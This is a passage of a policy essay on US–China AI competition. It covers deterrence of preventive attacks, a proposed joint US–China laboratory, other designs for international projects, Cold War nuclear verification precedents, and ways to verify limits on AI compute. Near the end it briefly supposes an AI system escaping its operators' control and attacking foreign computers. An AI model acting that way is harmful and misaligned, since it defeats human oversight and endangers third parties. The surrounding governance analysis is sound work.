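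If progress is gradual, Mazarr's resilience approach looks safer than MAIM, because neither side would face a moment when it had to attack or accept defeat. Resilience would help less if progress is sudden. A country whose own data centres are fully protected could still fall far behind, and it would then have a reason to attack its rival even if the rival's resilience left it no opportunity. Counting on gradual progress is risky because AI systems already do much of the work of building AI.

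### Protect, threaten, reassure

Karl Mueller, who helped write both the RAND commentary and the Rideout strategy, takes a broader view in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. He divides measures for averting preventive attacks into those that protect a project, those that threaten an attacker and those that reassure a rival.

Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can conceal its sites, defend them, build spare capacity or remove single points of failure. It can also strike the rival's means of attack first, at the risk of starting the war it wants to avoid. The state must pay for most protection in advance, and attackers can choose whichever weak point remains. If attackers have almost nothing to lose, they may try even when they will probably fail.

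A country that already has powerful armed forces can threaten retaliation more easily. But the threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might willingly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy a better one. Threatening a heavier response to a minor attack is less credible, and an attacker that expects to stay hidden may not fear any response. Mueller notes that a state could make retaliation more credible by placing valuable sites near civilians, because an attack on them would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites so that any attack remains limited. A government therefore has to decide whether deterring sabotage matters more than limiting the risk of war if sabotage occurs.

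Reassuring a rival makes peace more attractive to it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly out of strategic desperation, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. Transparency could ease such fears, and so might an American project that included allies, if Chinese leaders thought the allies would restrain the United States. But reputations change slowly, and foreign governments pay more attention to a state's actions than to its statements.

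The three approaches can interfere with one another. As Mueller puts it, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." A hidden, heavily defended project is hard to sabotage, but rivals then have less reason to believe that they could stop the owner from misusing the result. Mazarr's plan has this problem because it combines promises of restraint with advice to hide and disperse parts of the American AI industry. Deliberate vulnerability, as in MAIM, would be hard to arrange in the United States, where private companies own most of the sites and many sites duplicate one another.

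Some measures avoid the conflict. Spare capacity helps a country recover from an attack without giving it much new power to attack others, and Mueller sees no drawback in getting better at identifying attackers. Neither requires a state to hide its projects. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, since a frightened rival may act on the exaggeration. Washington has only limited control over such claims, because AI companies use them to attract investors.

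Sharing the technology itself would reassure a rival more, but it would also make the rival stronger. Mueller advises providing the benefits continuously and only while the other side behaves well, so that both would lose something by breaking the agreement.

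## The proposal for a joint US–China AI laboratory

The most direct way to share the technology would be to build it together. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China run a single AI laboratory, which would have to be the best in the world. Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib teaches law at the University of Houston. They had argued for cooperation a month earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

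### Why a promise to share is not enough

Goldstein and Salib fear that a state falling behind in the AI race would launch a preventive attack. They argue that both states would be safer if they got the technology at the same time.

The proposal rejects disarmament because AI has far more civilian uses than missiles do. When the United States and Russia agreed to limit their missile launchers in the New START treaty, each could spend the savings on something more useful. A state that gave up frontier AI would give up new medicines and faster economic growth. This is a strong objection to a ban on all advanced AI, but a weaker one to a limit on superintelligence alone, because that limit would leave states free to use the models they already have.

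AI is easier to share than missiles, because a country can give away a copy of a model and still have it. The leader could therefore help its rival catch up while losing almost nothing, and if it always did so, neither country could win the race.

A government could promise to share its best model, then keep it and hand over an inferior one. The rival could test the model it received, but not the one that was withheld. A joint laboratory would avoid this problem as long as its models were the best in the world. Both governments would have the best model because they had built it together, and neither would need to trust the other's account of its domestic models.

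### OpenSeek

The laboratory would begin as a merger of two leading companies. Goldstein and Salib suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, and call the result OpenSeek. It would offer the highest pay in the field, and both governments would direct their AI spending to it until it had the most compute in the world. Engineers from competing firms already share ideas at Silicon Valley parties, which annoys their employers. The partners in a joint laboratory would welcome such leaks because they would want to advance together.

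The staff would build one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would each get about half of the compute used to run the finished models. Otherwise, one government might have the same model as its rival but run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

Goldstein and Salib also expect the laboratory to be safer than two competing ones, because neither country would have to neglect safety to keep up with the other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk falls when competitors merge, which supports this expectation.

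The record of joint projects is mixed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in China in 1998, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that rival powers are building together in France. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced machine learning. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it. ITER could still produce useful physics after such a delay, but OpenSeek would fail in its main purpose as soon as another laboratory overtook it.

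A government may also refuse a joint project because it wants to protect unrelated secrets. Khrushchev turned down President Kennedy's proposal for a joint moon mission because he worried it would expose Soviet defences, according to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*. At the time, Soviet space rockets and missiles shared designs and launch sites. The best AI engineers in both countries may likewise know a good deal about military and intelligence work.

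### A second project in secret

Goldstein and Salib do not propose a ban on frontier training outside the laboratory. Companies such as Google, Anthropic and Alibaba could continue training frontier models, and either government could run its own project. The only safeguard is that the joint laboratory would have more talent and compute than anyone else.

In late 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China had 15 per cent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). If each put half of its compute into a joint US–China laboratory, the laboratory would have 45 per cent of the world total, but 37.5 per cent would remain elsewhere in the United States. For the laboratory to have ten times as much compute as the rest of the United States, both countries would have to contribute about 89 per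 cent of theirs. Private companies own most American compute and use it to serve their customers, so to reach that share the US government would have to buy or commandeer most of the industry.

Even with far more compute than a secret project, the joint laboratory might not stay ahead, because the secret project could take each new joint model and improve it. Suppose that each joint model scores 10 points higher than the last on some test, and that a small secret team can add 2 points to any model it starts from. The secret version would always be 2 points ahead, even though the joint laboratory does much more of the research.

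A secret model's small lead might be harmless, because most of the model's ability would come from work that both sides shared. The lead would be dangerous if AI systems that design their successors could turn it into a large one. This is one of the most likely ways for a state to gain the decisive military advantage that Goldstein and Salib want to prevent. Each government would therefore have some reason to suspect the other and to start its own project as insurance.

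The need to stay ahead also conflicts with the aim of working carefully. If the laboratory found a serious fault and stopped for six months to fix it, outside projects could catch up. A ban on large training runs elsewhere would remove that pressure. But the two governments would then have to check for hidden projects, which the joint laboratory was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Who holds the weights

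Goldstein and Salib do not say where the model weights would be kept. Each government would probably want a full copy, because adapting a model to national values usually involves training it further. With two copies, neither partner could cut the other off, and both would still have the model if the partnership collapsed. But either government could also train away the safeguards, and the weights could be stolen from two places instead of one.

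If the partners kept the weights in one country, its government could seize them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which sketches a project led by the United States and its allies, proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among nine founding countries. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Leaders of all nine would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

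These protections would work less well with only two partners. Both would have to agree to decrypt the weights, so either could stop the work during an unrelated dispute. A shutdown switch protects a partner only if the host cannot disconnect it first. Chips generally have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, which could give whoever controls the building a chance to copy them. Forethought recommends divided weights only if they prove technically feasible.

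A neutral site is another possibility. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest a country such as Singapore, which has strong relations with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore could not stop a great power from seizing the building, but the seizure would at least be obvious. But a neutral site would not fit well with the equal division of compute. If each country ran its version on chips at home, it would need the weights there too. If all the chips stayed in Singapore, both countries would depend on a foreign site for technology that their economies and armed forces used every day.

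### Equal models, unequal power

Based on the 2025 figures, an equal division would give each country 45 per cent of the world's compute. The United States would have to give up two-fifths of its compute, and China's share would triple. This would reverse years of American export controls. The partners would have to repeat the division with every new generation of chips, and the United States could not recall chips already in Chinese data centres.

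Other advantages would remain even if the compute were equal. China is the world's largest manufacturer and could mass-produce drones or missiles from new designs. The United States might have better data from its armed forces for adapting the model to military use. If the model doubled the output of every factory, a country that made twice as many drones as its rival would still make twice as many, but the difference between the two forces would double. Goldstein and Salib promise only to preserve the existing balance of power, and that balance could shift if AI helped with the things one side already did better.

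One argument for a joint laboratory is that neither side would gain a decisive military advantage from the best AI if both had it. But either might gain one by using it first. If the shared model could find and disable nuclear forces, each government could disarm the other and would know that the other could do the same. In Jervis's terms, attack would have the advantage over defence. A joint laboratory would remove the motive for a preventive attack, because neither side would be falling behind, but it could strengthen the motive for a pre-emptive attack in a crisis. If James Fearon is right to doubt that AI could reliably find and disable nuclear forces, both this danger and the danger of domination that the laboratory is meant to prevent are small.

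### Two governments and everyone else

The laboratory could also help spread dangerous capabilities. The partners would have to decide whether OpenSeek should release its models with open weights, as DeepSeek does. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that researchers with limited compute have been able to turn open models towards biological and cyber harm. Keeping the weights secret would reduce that risk, but the laboratory would combine the staff of two companies and answer to two governments, so many people could leak them.

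If the partners did keep the model to themselves, they would hold enormous power over other countries. Goldstein and Salib write that peace would only require "giving up a shot at ruling the world". This is true for the two partners, but other countries would have one supplier instead of competing American and Chinese ones. Abecassis and colleagues think that countries without frontier AI already have to choose between depending on foreign systems and being economically and militarily weak, and a joint laboratory would make that choice harder.

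Each partner could limit what the other did abroad, but neither would have much reason to limit what the other did to its own citizens. The plan for two national versions largely leaves this problem in place, since each government would decide which values its version followed. Both versions would also inherit any hidden fault in the base model. More researchers would be looking for such faults, but any they missed could affect the two most powerful countries at once.

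### Other designs for a shared project

Several other proposals change who belongs to the project and who controls it. *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, is named after Europe's joint particle physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes as its model the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites.

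| Design | Members | Who decides | Large training runs elsewhere | A member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US–China laboratory | The two rivals | Both governments, with no voting rule given | Allowed | Terms not given |
| MAGIC | Any state that signs the treaty | The signatories, with no voting rule given | Banned | Loses access to advanced chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and eight allies; others, including China, may buy in | The United States has 52% of votes; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and of founders | Members need approval | Loses AI-related trade if it trains large models alone |
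| CERN for AI | EU and nearby states, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Member states | Allowed | Can build or buy elsewhere |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized AI powers, without the United States or China | Appointed managers whom member states oversee | Allowed | Can build or buy elsewhere |

MAGIC deals most directly with the problem of a second project. It would be the only body allowed to train the most advanced models. Cloud-computing companies would block larger training runs anywhere else, and members would track advanced chips and refuse to sell them to non-member states. The staff would begin with GPT-4-level models and move on only after proving them safe. They would work cut off from the internet, accept monitoring of their private lives, and promise not to do similar work after leaving.

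Hausenloy and colleagues concede that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, so they propose that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. This leaves open whether both American and Chinese scientists would be among the few, which is what the two governments would care about most. They also do not discuss whether the plan is politically feasible. In 2023 they suggested limiting training runs to about 10²⁴ calculations and expected to lower the limit as methods improved. Forethought's draft treaty of January 2026 sets its limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

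Intelsat shows that a leading state may accept limits on its control. In 1964 the United States had by far the best communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. It took 60.1 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, but important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to persuade some of its allies. From 1973 a new agreement capped the American share at 40 per cent. Members could leave the common system fairly easily. They began to build their own regional satellite networks, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

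The Intelsat case is weaker evidence for cooperation between rivals, because one of Washington's main aims was to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Moscow launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The United States shared designs for ground stations widely, and some stations were operating in the Soviet Union by 1979, but it kept control of launch sites, which could also be used for missiles. Separating the useful part of the technology from the dangerous part was fairly easy with satellites but would be harder with a general-purpose AI model, because the same weights contain both.

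Forethought's version for AI leaves China out of the founding group because the United States would presumably refuse to include it. China could buy shares later, but even all the shares on sale would give it less than a quarter of the votes, too few to block a major decision alone. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would receive some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China would have little reason to rely on that promise, because the United States would have most of the votes. For China, this design would be closer to an American national project with allies than to joint development. Forethought acknowledges that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict.

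The bridge-power partnership would leave out both rivals. In a blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized powers pool their chips, data and researchers. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership would not need to lead the field to make its members less dependent on foreign systems and give them more influence over international rules.

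Such a partnership would do little to calm the rivalry between the United States and China. If it came close to the frontier, it would be a third competitor and could make the race more dangerous, but it is unlikely to get that close soon. In October 2025 the other G7 countries together had about 7 per cent as much AI compute as the United States. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* announced a European laboratory called EFAI on 2 December 2026. Seven countries are taking part, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at just over €1 billion. CFG estimated that a CERN for AI would need €30–35 billion over three years. EFAI is due to start work in 2027, when Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost $2.8 billion.

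### Sharing safety research alone

A government that refuses to share its best model might still share ways of making models safe. Bucknall and colleagues judge such cooperation by four risks. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, since some methods that make models better behaved also make them more useful. It could help the rival more than the country doing the sharing. It could expose other secrets, because two countries studying how AI might attack their computer networks would have to describe those networks. And it could let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

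They rate verification research and writing common protocols as the easier areas. Partners can develop ways to confirm a claim, such as how much compute a training run used, without revealing anything about how to build a better model. A partner might plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance later, but publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults would make this harder. Protocols, such as rules for reporting accidents or standards for protecting weights, mostly record what both sides already know. The main risk with protocols is political, because governments often use international standards to favour their own companies.

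Shared infrastructure and joint testing are harder. A shared computing cluster could train dangerous systems as well as safe ones. To find the worst a model can do, testers need techniques that bring out its full ability, which a rival could also use to improve its own models. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also involve national secrets, unlike most tests for false or biased answers.

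This ranking covers only risks and reflects the researchers' judgement rather than measurements. By their criteria, a joint laboratory would be among the riskiest forms of cooperation because it would deliberately advance the frontier of AI and strengthen the rival.

Shared safety research would make loss of control less likely, but each side would still fear falling behind. The research could even make restraint harder to agree on, because a state that sees less danger in racing needs more confidence that its rival will hold back before it will do so itself. The research would still be worth doing because it would make a race less likely to end in disaster, but it could not replace an agreement to limit the race.

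Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China passed Britain as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. China Focus' 2026 prize essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, argues that joint research on AI governance grew under the second Trump administration even as cooperation on policy broke down.

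Recent proposals are also far more modest than OpenSeek. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two governments to exchange technical advice on shared dangers without negotiating over access to American models. In May 2026 OpenAI, one of the two companies in Goldstein and Salib's imagined merger, backed an American-led body, with China as a member, that would oversee AI rather than build it, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.*

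### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

Supporters of joint safety research often cite nuclear scientists as a precedent. A November 2025 opinion article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, described how American and Soviet laboratories had worked together on nuclear safety while their governments remained rivals. The exchanges of the 1990s are a good test of this idea because the scientists came from institutions that designed nuclear weapons.

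From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian scientists worked together under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. They helped build a Russian system that tracked the location and condition of nuclear weapons. They also designed an "information barrier", a device that measured the radiation from a container but showed only a yes or no answer to an agreed question, such as whether it held weapons-grade plutonium. The Americans could check a claim about a warhead without learning the exact composition of its plutonium, which Russian law protected. The scientists demonstrated the device at Los Alamos in 2000, but the governments never used it to verify a treaty.

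Many of the scientists already knew one another from earlier joint work, which made it easier to protect secrets. An American could tell a Russian colleague that an approach would not work and avoid describing what the Americans had done instead. The exchange ended in 2005 because of rising costs and worsening relations.

The American exchange with China, which began in 1994, was much smaller and funded the equivalent of about two full-time staff. Officials approved each topic in advance, checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and decided which parts of the American laboratories the visitors could enter. In Beijing, the scientists built a model storage site for nuclear material, with American cameras, encrypted locks and a barcode system. By the end of 1998 they were planning to use the same methods at a working fuel plant.

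Both governments refused to share some things. A Chinese institute declined a joint experiment on detecting nuclear tests because the data might have let the Americans work out the size of past Chinese explosions. The United States refused to help Chinese scientists with older versions of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, although it had shared the basic design of such locks with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. American officials worried about revealing too much about their own weapons and about how such help would look at home.

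In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets on a large scale, partly through the laboratory exchanges. The accusation ended the exchange programme. American authorities held Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, for more than nine months on 59 charges, then dropped all but one. Later studies contradicted many of the committee's claims, and the public record contains no good evidence that the exchange helped Chinese spies, though successful spying might have left no public trace.

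The Chinese exchange covered locks, cameras and accounting for nuclear material, and its organisers excluded weapon designs. OpenSeek's staff, by contrast, would share every day the methods behind both countries' most powerful technology. A single spying allegation, true or false, could lead either government to withdraw, and its scientists would take home everything they had learned.

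## Verifying limits on AI development

In 1988, six years before those laboratory exchanges began, American and Soviet weapons scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Their Joint Verification Experiment helped end a dispute over whether rivals could check a limit on testing without learning too much about each other's bombs. Any agreement to limit AI would raise the question of whether rivals could check compliance without learning too much about each other's models and code.

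### Measuring a rival's bomb

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it for 16 years because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, relations improved after Mikhail Gorbachev's rise, and specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987. The two sides decided to try out their methods. Each country would set off one explosion at its own site, and both would measure it.

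The Americans wanted to use a technique called CORRTEX. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that a more powerful underground explosion produces a shock wave that travels faster at first, so the wave's speed gives an estimate of the yield. CORRTEX has to be close to the explosion, whereas seismic instruments can work from thousands of miles away. Troy Wade, then the most senior Energy Department official in the American weapons programme, recalled in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007) that the Americans needed a perfectly straight hole 30 metres from the one holding the Soviet bomb.

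At that distance, instruments can also pick up clues to a bomb's design, which both sides wanted to keep secret. Wade described a safeguard that the two governments had worked out for a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The visitors would send two complete sets of equipment. The hosts could take all the equipment apart to inspect it, then choose which set the visitors would use. Nobody used this procedure under the 1976 treaty, but Wade thought it was the first step towards the 1988 experiment. The Americans also made the Soviet technicians stay in the outpost of Mercury during six other US tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

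The Soviets said they could not drill a straight enough hole. When the Americans offered to drill it themselves, Wade expected the plan to collapse, but Moscow agreed. American crews flew a drilling rig, pipes and drilling mud to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Wade put the cost of the hole at about $12 million. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows airmen securing 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for a later flight.

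The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one in September. President Reagan said he hoped the experiment would give Moscow the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Moscow accepted it within limits, and the two governments agreed a verification protocol on 1 June 1990, the date of their joint statement on strategic stability (United Nations, *Treaty on the limitation of underground nuclear weapon tests*, 1974). The protocol provided for close measurements of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons and on-site inspections for those above 35 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The treaty on peaceful explosions took effect on 11 December (Conference on Disarmament, *Letter dated 28 February 1991 from the Representative of the United States*, 1991).

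Better instruments only partly explain this success. Critics of American policy have argued that seismic monitoring was already good enough to verify a test ban, and that the ban's opponents exaggerated the uncertainties to delay it. Relations had also improved before the experiment began.

The scientists also had the advantage of needing to agree on only one physical quantity. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on measurements which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. The closest AI equivalent to a bomb's yield is the amount of computation used to train a model. Inspectors could estimate this from the number of chips and how long they ran, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous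 the model is.

### Finding the chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that a state's declared AI projects are what it says they are and that it has no undeclared ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends ruling out undeclared projects by tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Small sites are hard to find, and several can work together on one training run. The chip supply chain, by contrast, depends on a few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The main exception is China's growing chip industry, whose output American inspectors would have the most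 trouble counting.

Inspectors could start with the records of factories and distributors, then visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. This would require permission to enter but no new technology. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. The delay in its replies limits how far away the chip can be, though this might reveal only its general area. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so the chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

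A full register of chips would also have military value because it would show a rival where every large data centre was, much as geologists under the 1946 plan would have located Soviet uranium mines. The transparency–security trade-off therefore arises even before inspectors ask to see code. This concern applies mainly to smaller sites and military ones, since a register would add little to what satellites already show of the largest sites.

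### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are computing. Both reports describe a way to do this. A data centre logs its work, inspectors confirm that the log is accurate, and the operator shows that the logged work leaves too little computing time for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors can test the log by re-running some of the declared work and comparing the results. To keep the code secret, they would do this in a small data centre that both sides had secured, and would learn only whether the results matched. The American and Russian information barrier for warheads worked on the same principle. Suppose that 2 per cent of the entries in a log are false, and that re-running a false entry always exposes it. If inspectors re-run 50 entries chosen at random, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one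 false entry, and if they re-run 125, the chance rises to 92 per cent.

Accounting for the remaining computing time is harder. If each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 chips does about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If inspectors cannot account for 2 per cent of that, the missing computation is enough for two training runs of 10²⁴ operations each. Some proposed treaties would ban any run above that size. Power meters and other sensors can help inspectors estimate a site's total computation, but the amount of computing done with a given amount of electricity depends on the task. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as an unsolved problem.

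Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips and check whether the traffic matched the declared work. Each side would have to trust the device, as the Americans and Soviets had to trust each other's test equipment. They could follow the 1976 procedure, in which the inspecting side supplies duplicates and the host examines them and chooses which to install. But a modern processor is much harder to examine than 1980s electronics. One proposal is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

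The most detailed evidence would come from features inside the chips. Some chips can already block unapproved software at startup, or process data in a protected area that their operator cannot read. Such a chip could keep a reliable record of its own work, but both sides would have to trust its designer and manufacturer. AI has made it harder to keep that record reliable. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. A state could use a similar model to look for flaws in the software that reports on its chips, although inspectors could also use one to find and repair the flaws first.

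A simpler method would physically limit how fast chips can exchange data. Chips that train a large model must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code. This method would stop working if researchers found ways to train with much less communication between chips.

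Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

| Layer | What it can show | What it could expose | Readiness in July 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | What each chip has run | Models, data and code, if the protection fails | Basic versions in use; dependable ones not ready | Both sides must trust the chip's makers |
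| Devices on the links between chips | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Models, data and code, if the device leaks | Suitable devices still to be designed or identified | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors outside chips, with re-running of work | Whether declared work explains a site's total use | How busy a site is; code, if the secured site leaks | Secured data centres still to be built | Estimates leave a margin of error |
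| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation an insider knows about | Whatever the informant tells | Ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Unrelated secrets that staff know | Ready | People can lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Any violation that spies or sensors detect | Whatever the rival can collect | In use | Hard to prove a finding to others |

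Whistleblowers can expose violations without any new technology, but a state may have to wait years for one to come forward. The Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for 17 years when a laboratory director exposed it. A secret AI project might need only months to reach its goal. It might also have fewer potential informants than it would have had a few years ago, because AI agents now do much of the work of building AI and the project could need fewer staff.

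Combining several verification methods helps only if the same trick does not defeat them all. Three independent methods that each detect half of all violations would together detect seven in eight. But devices fitted to registered chips would all miss a warehouse of unregistered ones, so verification still depends heavily on an accurate count of chips.

Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could eventually verify with confidence that large projects follow the rules, but that many of the technologies needed had yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents a somewhat more hopeful view of acting soon, because inspectors with enough physical access could often do without the missing technology. Governments may have to choose between more intrusive inspections now and less intrusive ones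 after years of research.

### A draft treaty and its limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, puts these methods into a full draft treaty. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 3×10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission, and smaller ones would not. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, since nobody can recall the weights that companies have already published.

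Under the draft, anyone who owned more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared, monitored site. States would have 120 days to register these chips and would update the register every 90 days. The draft follows the logic of the 1946 plan in treating any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. It would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

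The 16-chip limit is meant to make secret training impractically slow. If each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them do 6.4×10¹⁵, and would take about 1.6×10⁸ seconds, or five years, to do 10²⁴ operations. MIRI estimates two years, assuming that the chips run at half of their maximum rate and use a less precise number format, which roughly doubles their speed. It is safer to plan for the shorter time, because developers do train models in that format and the draft counts such operations in full.

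Under MIRI's assumptions, 16 unmonitored chips would need about ten weeks to reach the 10²³ limit on further training. That limit is therefore much easier to break in secret than the main one. This is a serious gap because someone who retrains a published model builds on a training run that may have been far larger than the draft would allow.

The draft depends heavily on each government policing its own territory. MIRI thinks intelligence services can find sites with 10,000 chips, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Police can use sales records and question technicians, but a government that wanted to cheat would not search thoroughly.

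The main remedy is a surprise inspection. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the agreement's Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, would first have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. In 1946 Baruch objected to a Soviet veto over punishment, but this veto would apply earlier, before anyone had established whether there was a violation. A refusal would arouse suspicion, though Iraq's refusals in the 1990s show that refusing is weak evidence of a violation. Both governments would also keep their own spies and satellites, and would receive all the information that the treaty's technical staff collected.

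The draft would also require anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to show inspectors all the training code and data, and to get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Either country could therefore stop a company in the other from training a medium-sized model.

### When training gets cheaper

Limits on computation become weaker as training methods improve. The draft uses roughly the same estimate as Aschenbrenner, that the number of operations needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows how quickly this would undermine the 16-chip limit if research continued at that rate.

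| Years from now | Time for 16 chips to match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today (at 4×10¹⁴ operations a second each) | The same, by MIRI's assumptions | Chip limit needed to keep the original delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 20 months | 8 months | 5 |
| 2 | 7 months | 12 weeks | 2 |
| 3 | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | less than 1 |

After three years, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers. The main limit would weaken too. At the same rate, a developer in December 2026 could match DeepSeek-V3, released two years earlier, with about 3×10²³ operations, which the draft would allow with permission. The treaty's technical staff could lower the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing agreed.

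This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. It admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and such a ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to verify. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. But a breakthrough might need only a few people, and some advances are large. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. The threefold estimate also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI agents raised the rate to tenfold a year, the changes in the table would take about 17 months instead of three years.

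AI progress has also made one of the draft's assumptions outdated. MIRI judged in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much. It warned that once a model could automate a large part of AI research, an agreement would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them. AI agents now do a good share of that research. By the draft's reasoning, inspectors in December 2026 would need to distinguish an agent writing ordinary software from one improving a training method. To do that, they would have to see much more of a company's daily work, which weakens the hope that a limit on scale could avoid intrusive inspection.

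### Rules about what to tell a rival

Governments that reject limits might still agree to keep each other informed. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting caps.

Under one measure, declared compute, each state reports its largest data centres and training projects. The naval powers exchanged lists of their warships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and the 1991 START agreement included a classified exchange of strategic weapons' locations. A declaration could keep a rival from mistaking a new cloud service for a bid for military dominance. Satellites could expose a false claim about a large site but could not reveal an undeclared small one.

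States could also warn each other of serious accidents, for example if an AI system escaped its operators' control and began attacking foreign computers. The warning could keep the victim from treating the accident as a deliberate attack. Such warnings require little verification, because the state that receives one gives up nothing in return. But governments tend to hide their failures, as Soviet officials did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

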